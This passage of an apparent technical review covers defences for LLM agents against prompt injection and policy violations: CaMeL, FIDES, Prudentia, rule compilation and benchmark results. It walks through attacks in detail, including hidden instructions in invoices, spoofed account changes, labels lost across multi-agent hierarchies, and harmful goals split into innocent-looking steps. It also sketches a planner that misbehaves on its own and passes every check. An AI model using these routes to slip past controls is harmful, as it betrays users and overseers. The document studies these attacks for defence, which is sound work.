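In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a way around this that uses two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, while the other reads untrusted data but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a working system based on this idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. If the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice, the steps are as follows.

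1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program in the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores it in a variable with the label "untrusted". The planner never sees the text.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which can't call any tools. The answer goes into another variable, which inherits the untrusted label.
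4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels of the arguments with the company's policy and either runs the tool or blocks it.

In simplified notation, the planner's program could look like this:

```
invoice = read_email(sender="plumber")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What amount is due?", invoice)
transfer(to=contacts["plumber"], amount=amount)
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden request for the customer list. The planner finished the program before the interpreter opened the invoice, and no line of the program reads the customer list. The quarantined model may well follow the request, but it can only return text, so the worst outcome is a wrong value in `amount`. Untrusted data can affect which of the planner's prepared branches the program takes but can't add new ones, a property Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity.

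Control-flow integrity would not prevent the attacker from changing the amount from 180 dollars to 480. The daily cap limits the loss to 500 dollars, and the money would still go to the plumber because the account number comes from the user's own contacts.

### An invoice with a new account number

Now suppose that an attacker writes to the user in the plumber's name, says that the firm has changed banks, and gives a new account number. This email contains no hidden command, and a human clerk might fall for it too. The planner expects invoices to state where the money should go, so its program takes the account number from the email:

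```
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", invoice)
transfer(to=account, amount=amount)
```

The interpreter reaches the last line with these labels:

| Part of the call | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| decision to call `transfer` | user's request | trusted |
| `account` | email | untrusted |
| `amount` | email | untrusted |

A sensible policy would require the decision to pay and the recipient to come from trusted data, and rely on the cap to limit the amount. The interpreter then blocks the payment because the recipient comes from untrusted data, without needing to detect the fraud. Costa and colleagues describe a rule of the same form for messages, which requires a trusted recipient but allows text from a web search.

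The result depends on the company choosing that rule. In their benchmark tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser rule for the tool that sends money. It checked only whether the decision to make the call was trusted and ignored the labels of the arguments, so it would have allowed this payment. If the plumber really has changed banks, the stricter rule also blocks the honest payment until the user confirms the new account.

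### How FIDES differs

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses the same kinds of labels, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. After each tool call, FIDES compares the result's label with the label of the planner's context. If the result is no more restricted, FIDES adds it to the context. Otherwise, FIDES stores the result in a variable and adds only the variable's name. The planner can pass that variable to a tool or a quarantined model without reading its contents. It can also open the variable, but then its whole context becomes untrusted and the policy restricts what it can do afterwards.

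This flexibility matters for tasks whose next step depends on a document's contents. Given the request "read my last three emails, and if one of them asks for a meeting, create the calendar event", the FIDES planner queries the quarantined model about whether any of the emails asks for a meeting and restricts the answer to yes or no. The label records this restriction, and a policy may accept the answer despite its untrusted source because the answer carries only one bit of information. An attacker could use that bit to trigger an unwanted meeting but not to write an instruction into the planner's context. Another query extracts the date and participants, which go to the calendar tool in a variable that the planner doesn't open.

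### Attack success and lost tasks

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for the Progent results. Its first version combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In a banking case, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while text planted by an attacker instructs it to send the attacker as much money as possible. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. The designers didn't use a language model to judge the results because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

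Costa and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-4o and counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and rejected them. With the checks off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and then acting on its contents. Hiding the data therefore greatly reduced the number of successful injections, and checking a rule before each tool call reduced it to zero.

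The cost shows in the tasks that agents complete when nobody attacks them. These figures are for OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model:

| Environment | Tasks | No defence | Labels and checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Travel | 20 | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |

Weighted by the number of tasks, the average is about 81% without a defence, 45% with labels and checks alone, and 62% with FIDES. The loss is largest in banking and Slack, where over 40% of the tasks require the planner to read untrusted text before it can choose its next action. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. Blocking these tasks is arguably correct, since otherwise anyone who can edit the file could direct the agent's payments. Other failures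 are unrelated to security, such as when the planner confuses its variable names, and these should become rarer as models improve.

Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without the defence, and no injections of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes and a customer pays for. These results come from a different model, o3, so they don't show that CaMeL reduces task completion less than FIDES does.

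Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons overstate how many tasks the defenses lose. The undefended agent makes payments without asking anyone, whereas many real products ask a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent completes with no human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that has to ask before each consequential action completed 24.3%. FIDES, which asks only when an action fails the policy check, completed 50.1%. Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, completed 59.1%, because its planner has access to the labels and rules and can take them into account. This is a good argument for a company that would otherwise have a person approve everything, but a company that would have trusted a well-trained model to act alone would still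 have fewer tasks completed.

Prudentia also lets the user vouch for a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email with ten chores needs one confirmation rather than ten. But the user has to notice anything malicious in the email, and the researchers assumed in their tests that people would reject harmful actions when asked to approve them.

The same researchers ran a second benchmark, WASP, that comes close to directly testing whether rules can replace safety training. An agent uses simulated versions of the websites GitLab and Reddit, where attackers have planted instructions in posts. On Reddit, the instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 36.1% to 61.1% of cases, depending on which of four OpenAI models ran it. With Prudentia the rate was zero for all four, so the outcome no longer depended on how susceptible the model was. Rules would need to have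 this effect to replace this part of safety training. The user tasks were easy for such a system, though, because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post and never needed to read the untrusted text.

All of these zeros come from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that twelve earlier defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks on such sets, did much worse against attacks designed for them, with most failing over 90% of the time. Those defences relied on trained models and detectors. An interpreter that compares labels is a harder target, but there is little direct evidence of how much harder. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adapted attack only on Progent, using a single handwritten template and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent lowered the average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack did no better, at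 2.6%. They describe this result as one small data point.

### Can a learned judge notice the source?

A learned judge could in principle do the same job by taking into account who gave an instruction. Ray tested this with 123 matched pairs made from AgentDojo tasks. Both versions in a pair contain the same tool call and instruction text, but in one the instruction comes from the user, and in the other it comes from a tool's output, so the agent has no authority to follow it. A judge earns one point for rating the unauthorised version as riskier and half a point for a tie, so a judge that considers only the action would average exactly 0.5.

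| Size of judge (parameters) | Unauthorised version rated riskier | Tie | Authorised version rated riskier | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

So the source barely affects some judges' scores, while it changes others' in nearly every pair. All three models are small by current standards, and a frontier model might get every pair right. The test also makes the task easier by presenting the two sources in a standard form, and it doesn't check whether the difference in scores is large enough to get the unauthorised call blocked. Comparing labels gets all 123 pairs right by construction, as long as the labels are correct.

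Ray also used learned judges to screen a running agent's tool calls, testing each judge on 949 AgentDojo cases. The 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of proposed calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The 7-billion-parameter judge, which had a more lenient threshold, blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance.

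### The planner has to be trusted

The guarantees of CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia cover only harm that starts in untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues state that all three systems treat the user, the planner and the tools as trusted. Their work leaves out users who talk the model into misbehaving, tool descriptions that contain planted instructions, and a planner that misreads the task or makes something up.

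These rules therefore don't protect against a badly aligned planner. Suppose the planner decides by itself to send the plumber's 180 dollars to another account and writes that account number into its program. The planner has read only the user's request, so the number gets the label "trusted" and the interpreter makes the payment. The label is accurate in that no outsider influenced the number, but it doesn't show whether the planner made a good choice.

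We can write this in terms of the earlier formula by splitting the harmful proposals into those that untrusted data causes, at a rate *q*₁, and those that come from the planner itself, at a rate *q*₂:

harm rate = *q*₁ × *m*₁ + *q*₂ × *m*₂.

With correct labels and a strict policy, *m*₁ is zero for the actions the policy covers. But *m*₂ is close to one, unless another rule, such as the payment cap, stops the action. Suppose a model has *q*₁ = 10%, *q*₂ = 1% and *m*₂ = 1. The harm rate is 1%. If the company skips all training against prompt injection and *q*₁ rises to 50%, the harm rate is still 1%. If weaker training raises *q*₂ to 5% instead, the harm rate rises to 5%, because the labels don't stop harm that starts with the planner.

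A planner can also act on a guess without breaking any rule. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues found that the planner sometimes changed the password after seeing only that a transaction was large, without opening its untrusted description. The policy permitted this because the planner had read nothing untrusted. The guess was right, but the policy would have permitted the change even if it had been wrong.

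### Wrong labels and missed flows

Someone has to decide which data is untrusted. For the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This works well for testing the mechanism, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will target. Users can also cause data to be mislabelled. If the user pastes the text of the plumber's email into the request instead of letting the assistant fetch it, a system that trusts everything the user types will treat the attacker's account number as trusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES also treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it.

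Labels also miss some leaks. FIDES tracks data that flows directly into a message, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions, so it guarantees less than noninterference. Costa and colleagues accept this because they consider full noninterference too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)* describes a related flaw in CaMeL, which can miss a flow when a program skips a branch. In a simplified example, a program sets the reply to "Tuesday" and changes it to "Wednesday" only if Acme is not on the confidential customer list. If Acme is on the list, the reply doesn't change, so "Tuesday" is still labeled non-confidential even though it reveals that Acme is a customer.

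Labels can get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator asks a database agent for details of job applicants and then tells a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both handle this text as untrusted. But the coordinator includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, which trusts such requests as if they came from a user. The notification agent's planner reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its program. The researchers show that, under mild assumptions, control-flow integrity fails in any hierarchy of this kind in which some tool returns untrusted data.

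Multi-CaMeL addresses this weakness by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which preserves the labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the weakness, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. Agents also complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss is smaller with stronger models.

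Untrusted text can take a similar route through the user. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent recommend a particular place to visit, and FIDES doesn't prevent this because the agent only displays text and calls no forbidden tool. If the user asks which account the plumber uses, the assistant may display the attacker's number, and the user may then type it into a new request, where it counts as trusted. Costa and colleagues note that the displayed text still has its untrusted label, so the software could show a warning next to it or refuse to display it.

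## How much of a written policy can be turned into rules

Labels do not stop harm that the planner causes by itself, so a company needs other rules that limit actions directly. These usually start as a written policy, such as an airline's conditions for refunds. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined how much of such a policy ordinary code can enforce. Their study, from April 2026, is also the source of the earlier figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

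The researchers first collected 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents and looked for the requirements that the agents were supposed to meet. They found none in 49 (61%). In AgentHarm, for example, an agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but gets no instruction to put safety above obedience. Another 19 (24%) give only a goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. In total, 85% of the benchmarks have no verifiable requirement. Seven have requirements that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions, and the researchers could not classify the other five.

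An engineer can't write code for an undefined goal, and even the designers of a benchmark may apply such a goal inconsistently. In one benchmark for sales agents, a user asks whether recent discussions show that a potential customer is qualified. The agent is supposed to refuse on privacy grounds in one task but answer a nearly identical question in another, so no single rule would be right in both.

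### Six kinds of rule

Hong and colleagues then studied three benchmarks in detail: τ²-Bench, CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant, and MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so they had language models write one with 88 requirements. For each requirement in the three policies, they checked whether any of six kinds of rule could enforce it.

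| Kind of rule | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation (checking a call's arguments against company records) | Before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the user |
| User confirmation | Have the software, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
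| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of text from the model |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep data about other passengers away from the agent |

One study found that rules could enforce 74% of the policy requirements, not counting sentences that only give information or that an agent could not act on.

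| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Most of these rules are easy to write. API validation alone covers about two thirds of the 93 enforceable requirements, and the first four kinds of rule listed together cover 95%. Only five requirements, all from the medical policy, need temporal logic or information flow. Many of the simple checks could have been built into the tools. In τ²-Bench, for example, the software relies on the model to apply the rule that a customer can't cancel a flight already flown.

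The other 26% of requirements mostly concern what the agent says or how it interprets the user:

- **Tone.** The medical assistant must stay neutral and avoid giving medical judgements.
- **Invented information.** The airline agent may not tell a customer anything that did not come from the customer or the tools.
- **Order of the conversation.** The airline agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
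- **Common sense.** The airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

When code can't check a requirement, an engineer can sometimes replace it with a similar one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest locking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Under this rule, a customer who asks for "some money back" would get nothing.

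### Violations and task success

The researchers wrote the rules and ran agents with and without them. A violation here means breaking a requirement that the rules enforce.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
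| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the rules on, the violation rate is necessarily zero in every row, because the same rules define violations and block them. Agents also completed no fewer tasks, which is more informative. The gains in task completion on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant, while those on τ²-Bench could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent often finds a permitted way to finish the task once an error message explains the block.

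The two τ²-Bench rows show how upgrading the model compares with adding rules. GPT-5 without rules still committed violations in 20% of runs, and in another 10% the researchers could not tell whether one had occurred. GPT-4o with rules committed none. For these 42 requirements, adding rules prevented violations better than upgrading the model did. However, GPT-4o with rules completed 48% of tasks, while GPT-5 without rules completed 68%. The experiment also did not test the nine τ²-Bench requirements that rules can't enforce, where the upgrade may have helped as well.

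CAR-bench separately scores how well an agent follows the whole policy, partly using a language-model judge and without using the researchers' rules. This score rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the rules on, which is some evidence that the benefit is not just a result of how it was defined.

### What the 74% figure covers

The 74% describes requirements that somebody had already stated in a checkable form. Hong and colleagues could assess whether code can enforce a requirement only in benchmarks that had one, which ruled out at least 68 of the 80. They also had a model write the first 50 of the medical requirements and asked it for verifiable rules. They call 74% a conservative lower bound because a better engineer might find ways to enforce more of the list. That is fair for the three policies, but the figure does not estimate the share of all possible harm that rules can stop.

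It also counts requirements, while the miss rate *m* counts harmful proposals. Let *a* be the share of an agent's harmful proposals that break a requirement the rules enforce. If the rules work perfectly, then

*m* = 1 − *a*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that out of 100 harmful proposals, 60 break a requirement that code can check, 15 break a stated requirement that code can't check, and 25 break nothing in the policy. The rules would miss the last two groups, or 40% of the harmful proposals, regardless of what share of the policy's sentences had been turned into code.

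For *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for the retail, airline and telecom agents in τ²-Bench, covering only the requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce. The rules worked as intended and let no forbidden call through. But a language-model judge that applied the full written policy still found a violation in 5.6% of runs, compared with 9.7% without the rules. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the rules removed only about two fifths of the violating runs. The exact fraction is unreliable, because the judge makes mistakes and was also one of the five models under test. Still, the result shows that the reduction in harm can differ considerably from the share of the policy that the rules cover.

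### Narrow and general agents

All five benchmarks with general verifiable rules test agents built for one kind of business. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules, although one gives separate instructions for each task.

The airline agent has 16 tools, and an engineer can write down when the company allows each one. The company already knows most of these rules because its human staff needed them too. A general agent that can run commands on a computer has no fixed list of actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the set of possible actions as open, because the agent combines tools as it works, visits arbitrary web addresses and can produce sequences of any length. The same command to delete a folder may clear temporary files on one computer and destroy the only copy of a thesis on another.

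Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, but these instructions often leave out information needed to turn them into rules. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,361 policies from such files in 64 popular projects. They judged that 83% concern something software can observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. But only 26.4% of those observable policies, or about 22% of all the policies, contain everything needed to write the rule.

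"Never push to main directly" can become a rule as written, because it names the command and the branch of the code it protects. To turn "Run the full test suite before committing" into a rule, someone first has to find out which command runs the project's tests. Enforcing a ban on updating software packages without approval requires knowing what the user has approved in the current task.

The 22% is not directly comparable to the 74%. Many of these policies concern programming style rather than safety, and a policy with a missing detail can still be enforced if someone looks the detail up. Still, a fixed set of rules written in advance would cover only a small part of what these projects require.

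Zheng and colleagues have the agent fill in the details, since it has already read the project and the task. This works less well as a replacement for safety training, because an agent with bad aims could write itself a useless rule. Their system therefore separates rules loaded before the agent starts, which it cannot weaken, from rules it writes for itself, which help only if it is cooperative. In a test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, an agent wrote safety rules that the system loaded before each task began. These rules prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour seen without them. The match with Hong and colleagues' figure is a coincidence.

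*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) also uses language models to turn project instructions into checks. Coding agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints when they got feedback from these checks, compared with 67.0% when they had only the instructions in their prompt. Some constraints, such as a ban on one component using another's stored settings, depend on what a piece of code is for. A model judge checks these and only issues warnings, because it might be wrong.

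### From policy text to working rules

Hong and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, which requires knowledge of both the business and programming. They left out ten of the enforceable medical requirements because they had no expert who could list, for example, the right dosage units for each drug.

Alternatively, a language model can translate the policy into rules once, before the agent is deployed. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that does this in four steps.

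1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the condition should control. People prepare the list in advance. The model repeats the step five times, and the system keeps only rules that a majority of the attempts produce.
3. Ordinary code compares each proposed rule with the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects rules that could not work.
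4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

For example, the model matches the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" to the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. The finished rule blocks that tool whenever the condition holds, without using a language model to decide.

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer. Without enforcement, an agent running on Google's open model Gemma broke at least one of these rules in 66.3% of the airline calls that changed a record and in 30.8% of the retail ones. With the compiled rules, the rates fell to 2.6% and 6.9%. The rates without enforcement depend on how one reads the policy. Both companies require the customer's confirmation before a change, and the researchers counted each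 "yes" as covering one change. If a single "yes" may cover several announced changes, those rates are 36.8% and 13.6%.

The researchers also gave the ten airline rules, unchanged, to an agent running on Meta's Llama 3.3. This comes close to testing whether rules can replace safety training, because without rules Llama committed more violations than Gemma (1.44 per run, compared with 0.94). With the rules, both models committed about 0.01 violations per run and completed similar shares of their tasks, 46.8% for Llama and 47.6% for Gemma.

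The result is weaker evidence of useful work. With the rules on, Llama made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of its 117 successful runs. Changing nothing is correct when a customer asks for something the policy forbids, as many customers in this benchmark do. A company whose customers mostly make permitted requests might see worse results.

### Mistakes in drafted rules

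The rules the model first proposed were often unusable. In the third step, the system repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for structural defects. One retail rule blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so every tool would have stayed blocked. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

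A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules required the customer to log in first, which would have blocked every call because that system has no login tool.

Structural checks can't catch a working rule that misstates the policy. A telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The system turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught the error by testing the rule against recordings of earlier runs. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

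This replay reveals only rules that block legitimate work very often. The rule on basic economy flights passed, even though it blocks a tool that also handles cabin upgrades, which the airline allows on these tickets. In a sample of refused calls, at least four were legitimate upgrades. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it.

The model can also miss a clause, which leaves no rule to test. It drew rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail runs, 21 were breaches of two clauses that the model had never turned into rules, one of which limits where a refund may go. The researchers' checker had at first missed both clauses too. When they added the clauses to the checker, the measured violation rate with the rules on rose from 3.3%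 to 6.9%.

Yu and colleagues work for the company that owns the system. They publish the translated rules but not the code, so outsiders can't repeat the translation.

### Coverage and false blocks

Correcting a rule that never blocks anything can make an agent much less useful. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one compiled rule checked for a `recipient` argument in tools that don't have one, so it never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 prompt injections succeeded. After the system corrected the rule, none did, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. An agent without any rules completed 90.5%. The corrected rule lets the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user has named, but much of the work in Slack involves links and channels that the agent finds by reading messages.

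A high rate of blocking is weak evidence of good coverage. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate Hong and colleagues' 88 medical requirements into Cedar, the policy language from AWS. They then applied the translated rules to recorded runs in which the 23 hand-written medical rules were already in force. In the ordinary tasks, which were not designed to provoke violations, the agent tried to change a medical record in 86 runs, and the translated rules would have blocked 85 of those runs.

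Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy. Some of the blocked runs probably broke the policy, for instance by skipping a required confirmation. But a rule forbidding all changes to medical records would score slightly higher, and the researchers did not measure how many tasks the agent could still complete.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can directly check whether the rules agree with the written policy on every action the agent could take, because ordinary language is ambiguous. A company can instead test its rules on examples and have someone who knows the business read them, which is easier for ten airline rules than for everything a general agent might do.

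## Harm that passes every rule

Even if a company turns every checkable sentence of its policy into a correct rule, some harmful actions will still go through because they break none of the rules. The company can catch some of these actions by giving the rules more information, such as who owns a bank account. For the rest, it depends on the model's own conduct or on people who review the work.

### The same action with a different intent

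An agent may read a stored password to repair a broken service or to steal the password. The command is identical in both cases, so a rule that checks only the command has to allow both or block both.

In *AgentTrust* (2026), Yang tested whether more rules would help with such cases. His text-matching rules had missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection of 189 cloud, database and software-package commands. He wrote more rules by hand, using separate development examples, and tested them on the same collection. A verdict counted as correct only if it was the right one of four options: allow, warn, block or hold for review. He also tested a learned judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

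| Category | Yang's label | Original rules | With added rules | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | fixed signature | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Files and settings | mixed | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud accounts and secrets | mixed | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic | depends on intent | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build pipelines | depends on intent | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Software packages | depends on intent | 50% | 50% | 80% |
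| Monitoring | depends on intent | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | depends on intent | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All | | 48% | 56% | 85% |

Yang concludes that rules can detect threats with a fixed signature, such as a command that deletes a whole disk, but "by construction" cannot detect threats that depend on intent.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, because accuracy rose by 12 or 13 points in two of the five categories that he labels as dependent on intent and did not change in the other three. He also wrote the pack for cloud services, build pipelines and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, so it may have contained few rules about databases or packages. The categories are also small, averaging about 24 actions each. The accuracy figures understate the benefit. The added rules cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 52.9% to 33.3%, with no increase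 in false alarms. If *q* stayed constant, that would prevent more than a third of the remaining harm.

The logical argument is correct for identical commands, but it applies to language models as well as rules. If two identical commands need opposite verdicts, a judge that reads only the command and answers consistently gets at least one of them wrong. The judge made errors on 14% of the database actions, so at most 28% of them could have belonged to such pairs. Most of the actions must therefore have contained some visible sign of whether they were harmful, and the rules did not test for it.

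Rules that use more than text patterns can test for some of these signs. The pairs below are based on Yang's examples.

| Harmless action | Harmful action | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Send usage statistics to the company's monitoring service | Send passwords to a stranger's server | A list of approved destinations |
| Upload a finished program to an approved storage service | Upload passwords to the same service | Labels that record who may read the data |
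| Read 100 rows of a table to answer a question | Copy the whole table to an outside address | A check on the structure of the database query |
| Read a password to repair a service | Read the same password to steal it | Nothing in the command itself |

Even in the last case, a rule may prevent the harm without identifying the intent. A thief has to get the password out of the system, and a data-flow rule can block that later step. If someone planted the request for the password in a document, a provenance label can also show that the request did not come from the user.

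Provenance labels don't help when the wrong value comes from a trusted source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a quarterly summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. Nobody has attacked the system and the directory is trusted, so a check on the source allows the email.

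Their system, IntentFlow, also checks what the user asked for. A language model turns the request into a list of authorised recipients, files and other values, and ordinary code compares each tool call with this list. In 50 cases like the one above, a check on provenance alone allowed every wrong call. IntentFlow blocked all 50 and still completed 50 matching harmless tasks.

The researchers also ran 200 attacks, most of which changed who or what a call would reach.

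| What the attack changed | Attacks | Successful against IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, participant, file, attachment or web service | 134 | 0 |
| Database query | 34 | 0 |
| Content, such as the text of a message | 32 | 24 |

These tests were artificial because the researchers gave IntentFlow a correct list of what each user wanted and told it which documents contained injected text. In a separate test of requests to web services, IntentFlow stopped every attack but completed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. Asking the user about unclear cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answers correctly.

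Information about the current task's purpose can make such a check more precise. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) compares that purpose with the purposes for which the company may use each piece of data. It could allow a value calculated from a customer's income in a financing request but block the same value in a marketing request. It recognises only exact copies and calculations that the company has registered, so it would miss a paraphrase.

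Measuring how strongly outside text influenced an action is less reliable than checking whether the action was authorised, because legitimate actions also depend on outside text. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) compares two changes to an authorised action. One replaces the intended recipient, Alice, with an unauthorised one, Mallory. The other keeps Alice but has a legitimate tool supply a value that the user had supplied before. On average, the harmless change moved the influence score further than the harmful one. A threshold that avoided all false alarms in the test missed most of the unauthorised actions.

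Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, shows that two identical transcripts can need opposite verdicts if different policies apply, so no classifier that reads only the transcript can get both right. Xiao also tested a filter that flags replies that closely resemble the documents an agent has read. The filter did not take into account the user's request, which determined whether copying was allowed, and it flagged all 123 replies in which agents had correctly quoted or reused text as asked.

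### Allowed actions that add up to harm

Actions that each comply with the rules can still cause harm together. Suppose a rule lets an assistant pay up to 500 dollars a day to any one recipient. If three recipients' accounts belong to the same person, that person can receive 1,500 dollars a day without any payment breaking the cap. With *n* accounts, the limit is 500*n* dollars a day, so the cap limits the total daily loss only if something also limits the number of accounts.

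A richer check helps a great deal here. If the company has a reliable record of who owns each account, the code can keep a running total for each owner. Otherwise it can limit the total across all recipients, for example to 2,000 dollars a day. This requires no information about owners, but it would block harmless payments on a day with many bills. Both limits are safety properties in the formal sense, so a gate that remembers the right information can enforce them exactly. But someone has to anticipate which combination of actions would be harmful.

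This is harder for an agent that can operate a whole computer. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests such agents by pairing each harmful goal with a series of steps that look legitimate individually. Attacks succeeded in 73.63% of cases when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran on the model Qwen3-Coder. So Qwen3-Coder, despite its safety training, did not reliably recognise the harmful combinations either.

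*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) argues that judging each step separately is therefore not enough, and that evidence about the whole sequence should influence the model as it chooses its next action. It recommends this over checking finished tool calls because such a check depends on the format of each system's tools. This is a reasonable argument for moving some of the protection into the model, but it doesn't apply to simple totals, such as the one for the payment limit, which ordinary code can calculate more reliably.

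Sometimes no single record contains all the steps. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out that harmless parts can combine into a harmful whole, and that a filter applied to one conversation has no information about the others. They note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional Laws of Robotics, where several robots together poison a person by each doing something that seems innocent. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a shared record for all its agents and sessions, but that record won't include steps taken at other companies.

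### Harm inside permitted output

A tool call can be permitted and reach the right destination but still contain something harmful. A coding agent may save a program with a security flaw in the folder where it is supposed to work. An assistant may write a summary that leaves out the main argument against a supplier, or give a user bad financial advice. A rule on recipients and file locations would not block any of this. IntentFlow allowed 24 of the 32 attacks on content because the altered text went to an authorised place.

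*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a cost-cutting business plan that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. A ban on certain words would not reliably catch this, because the harm depends on what the plan would do to those clients.

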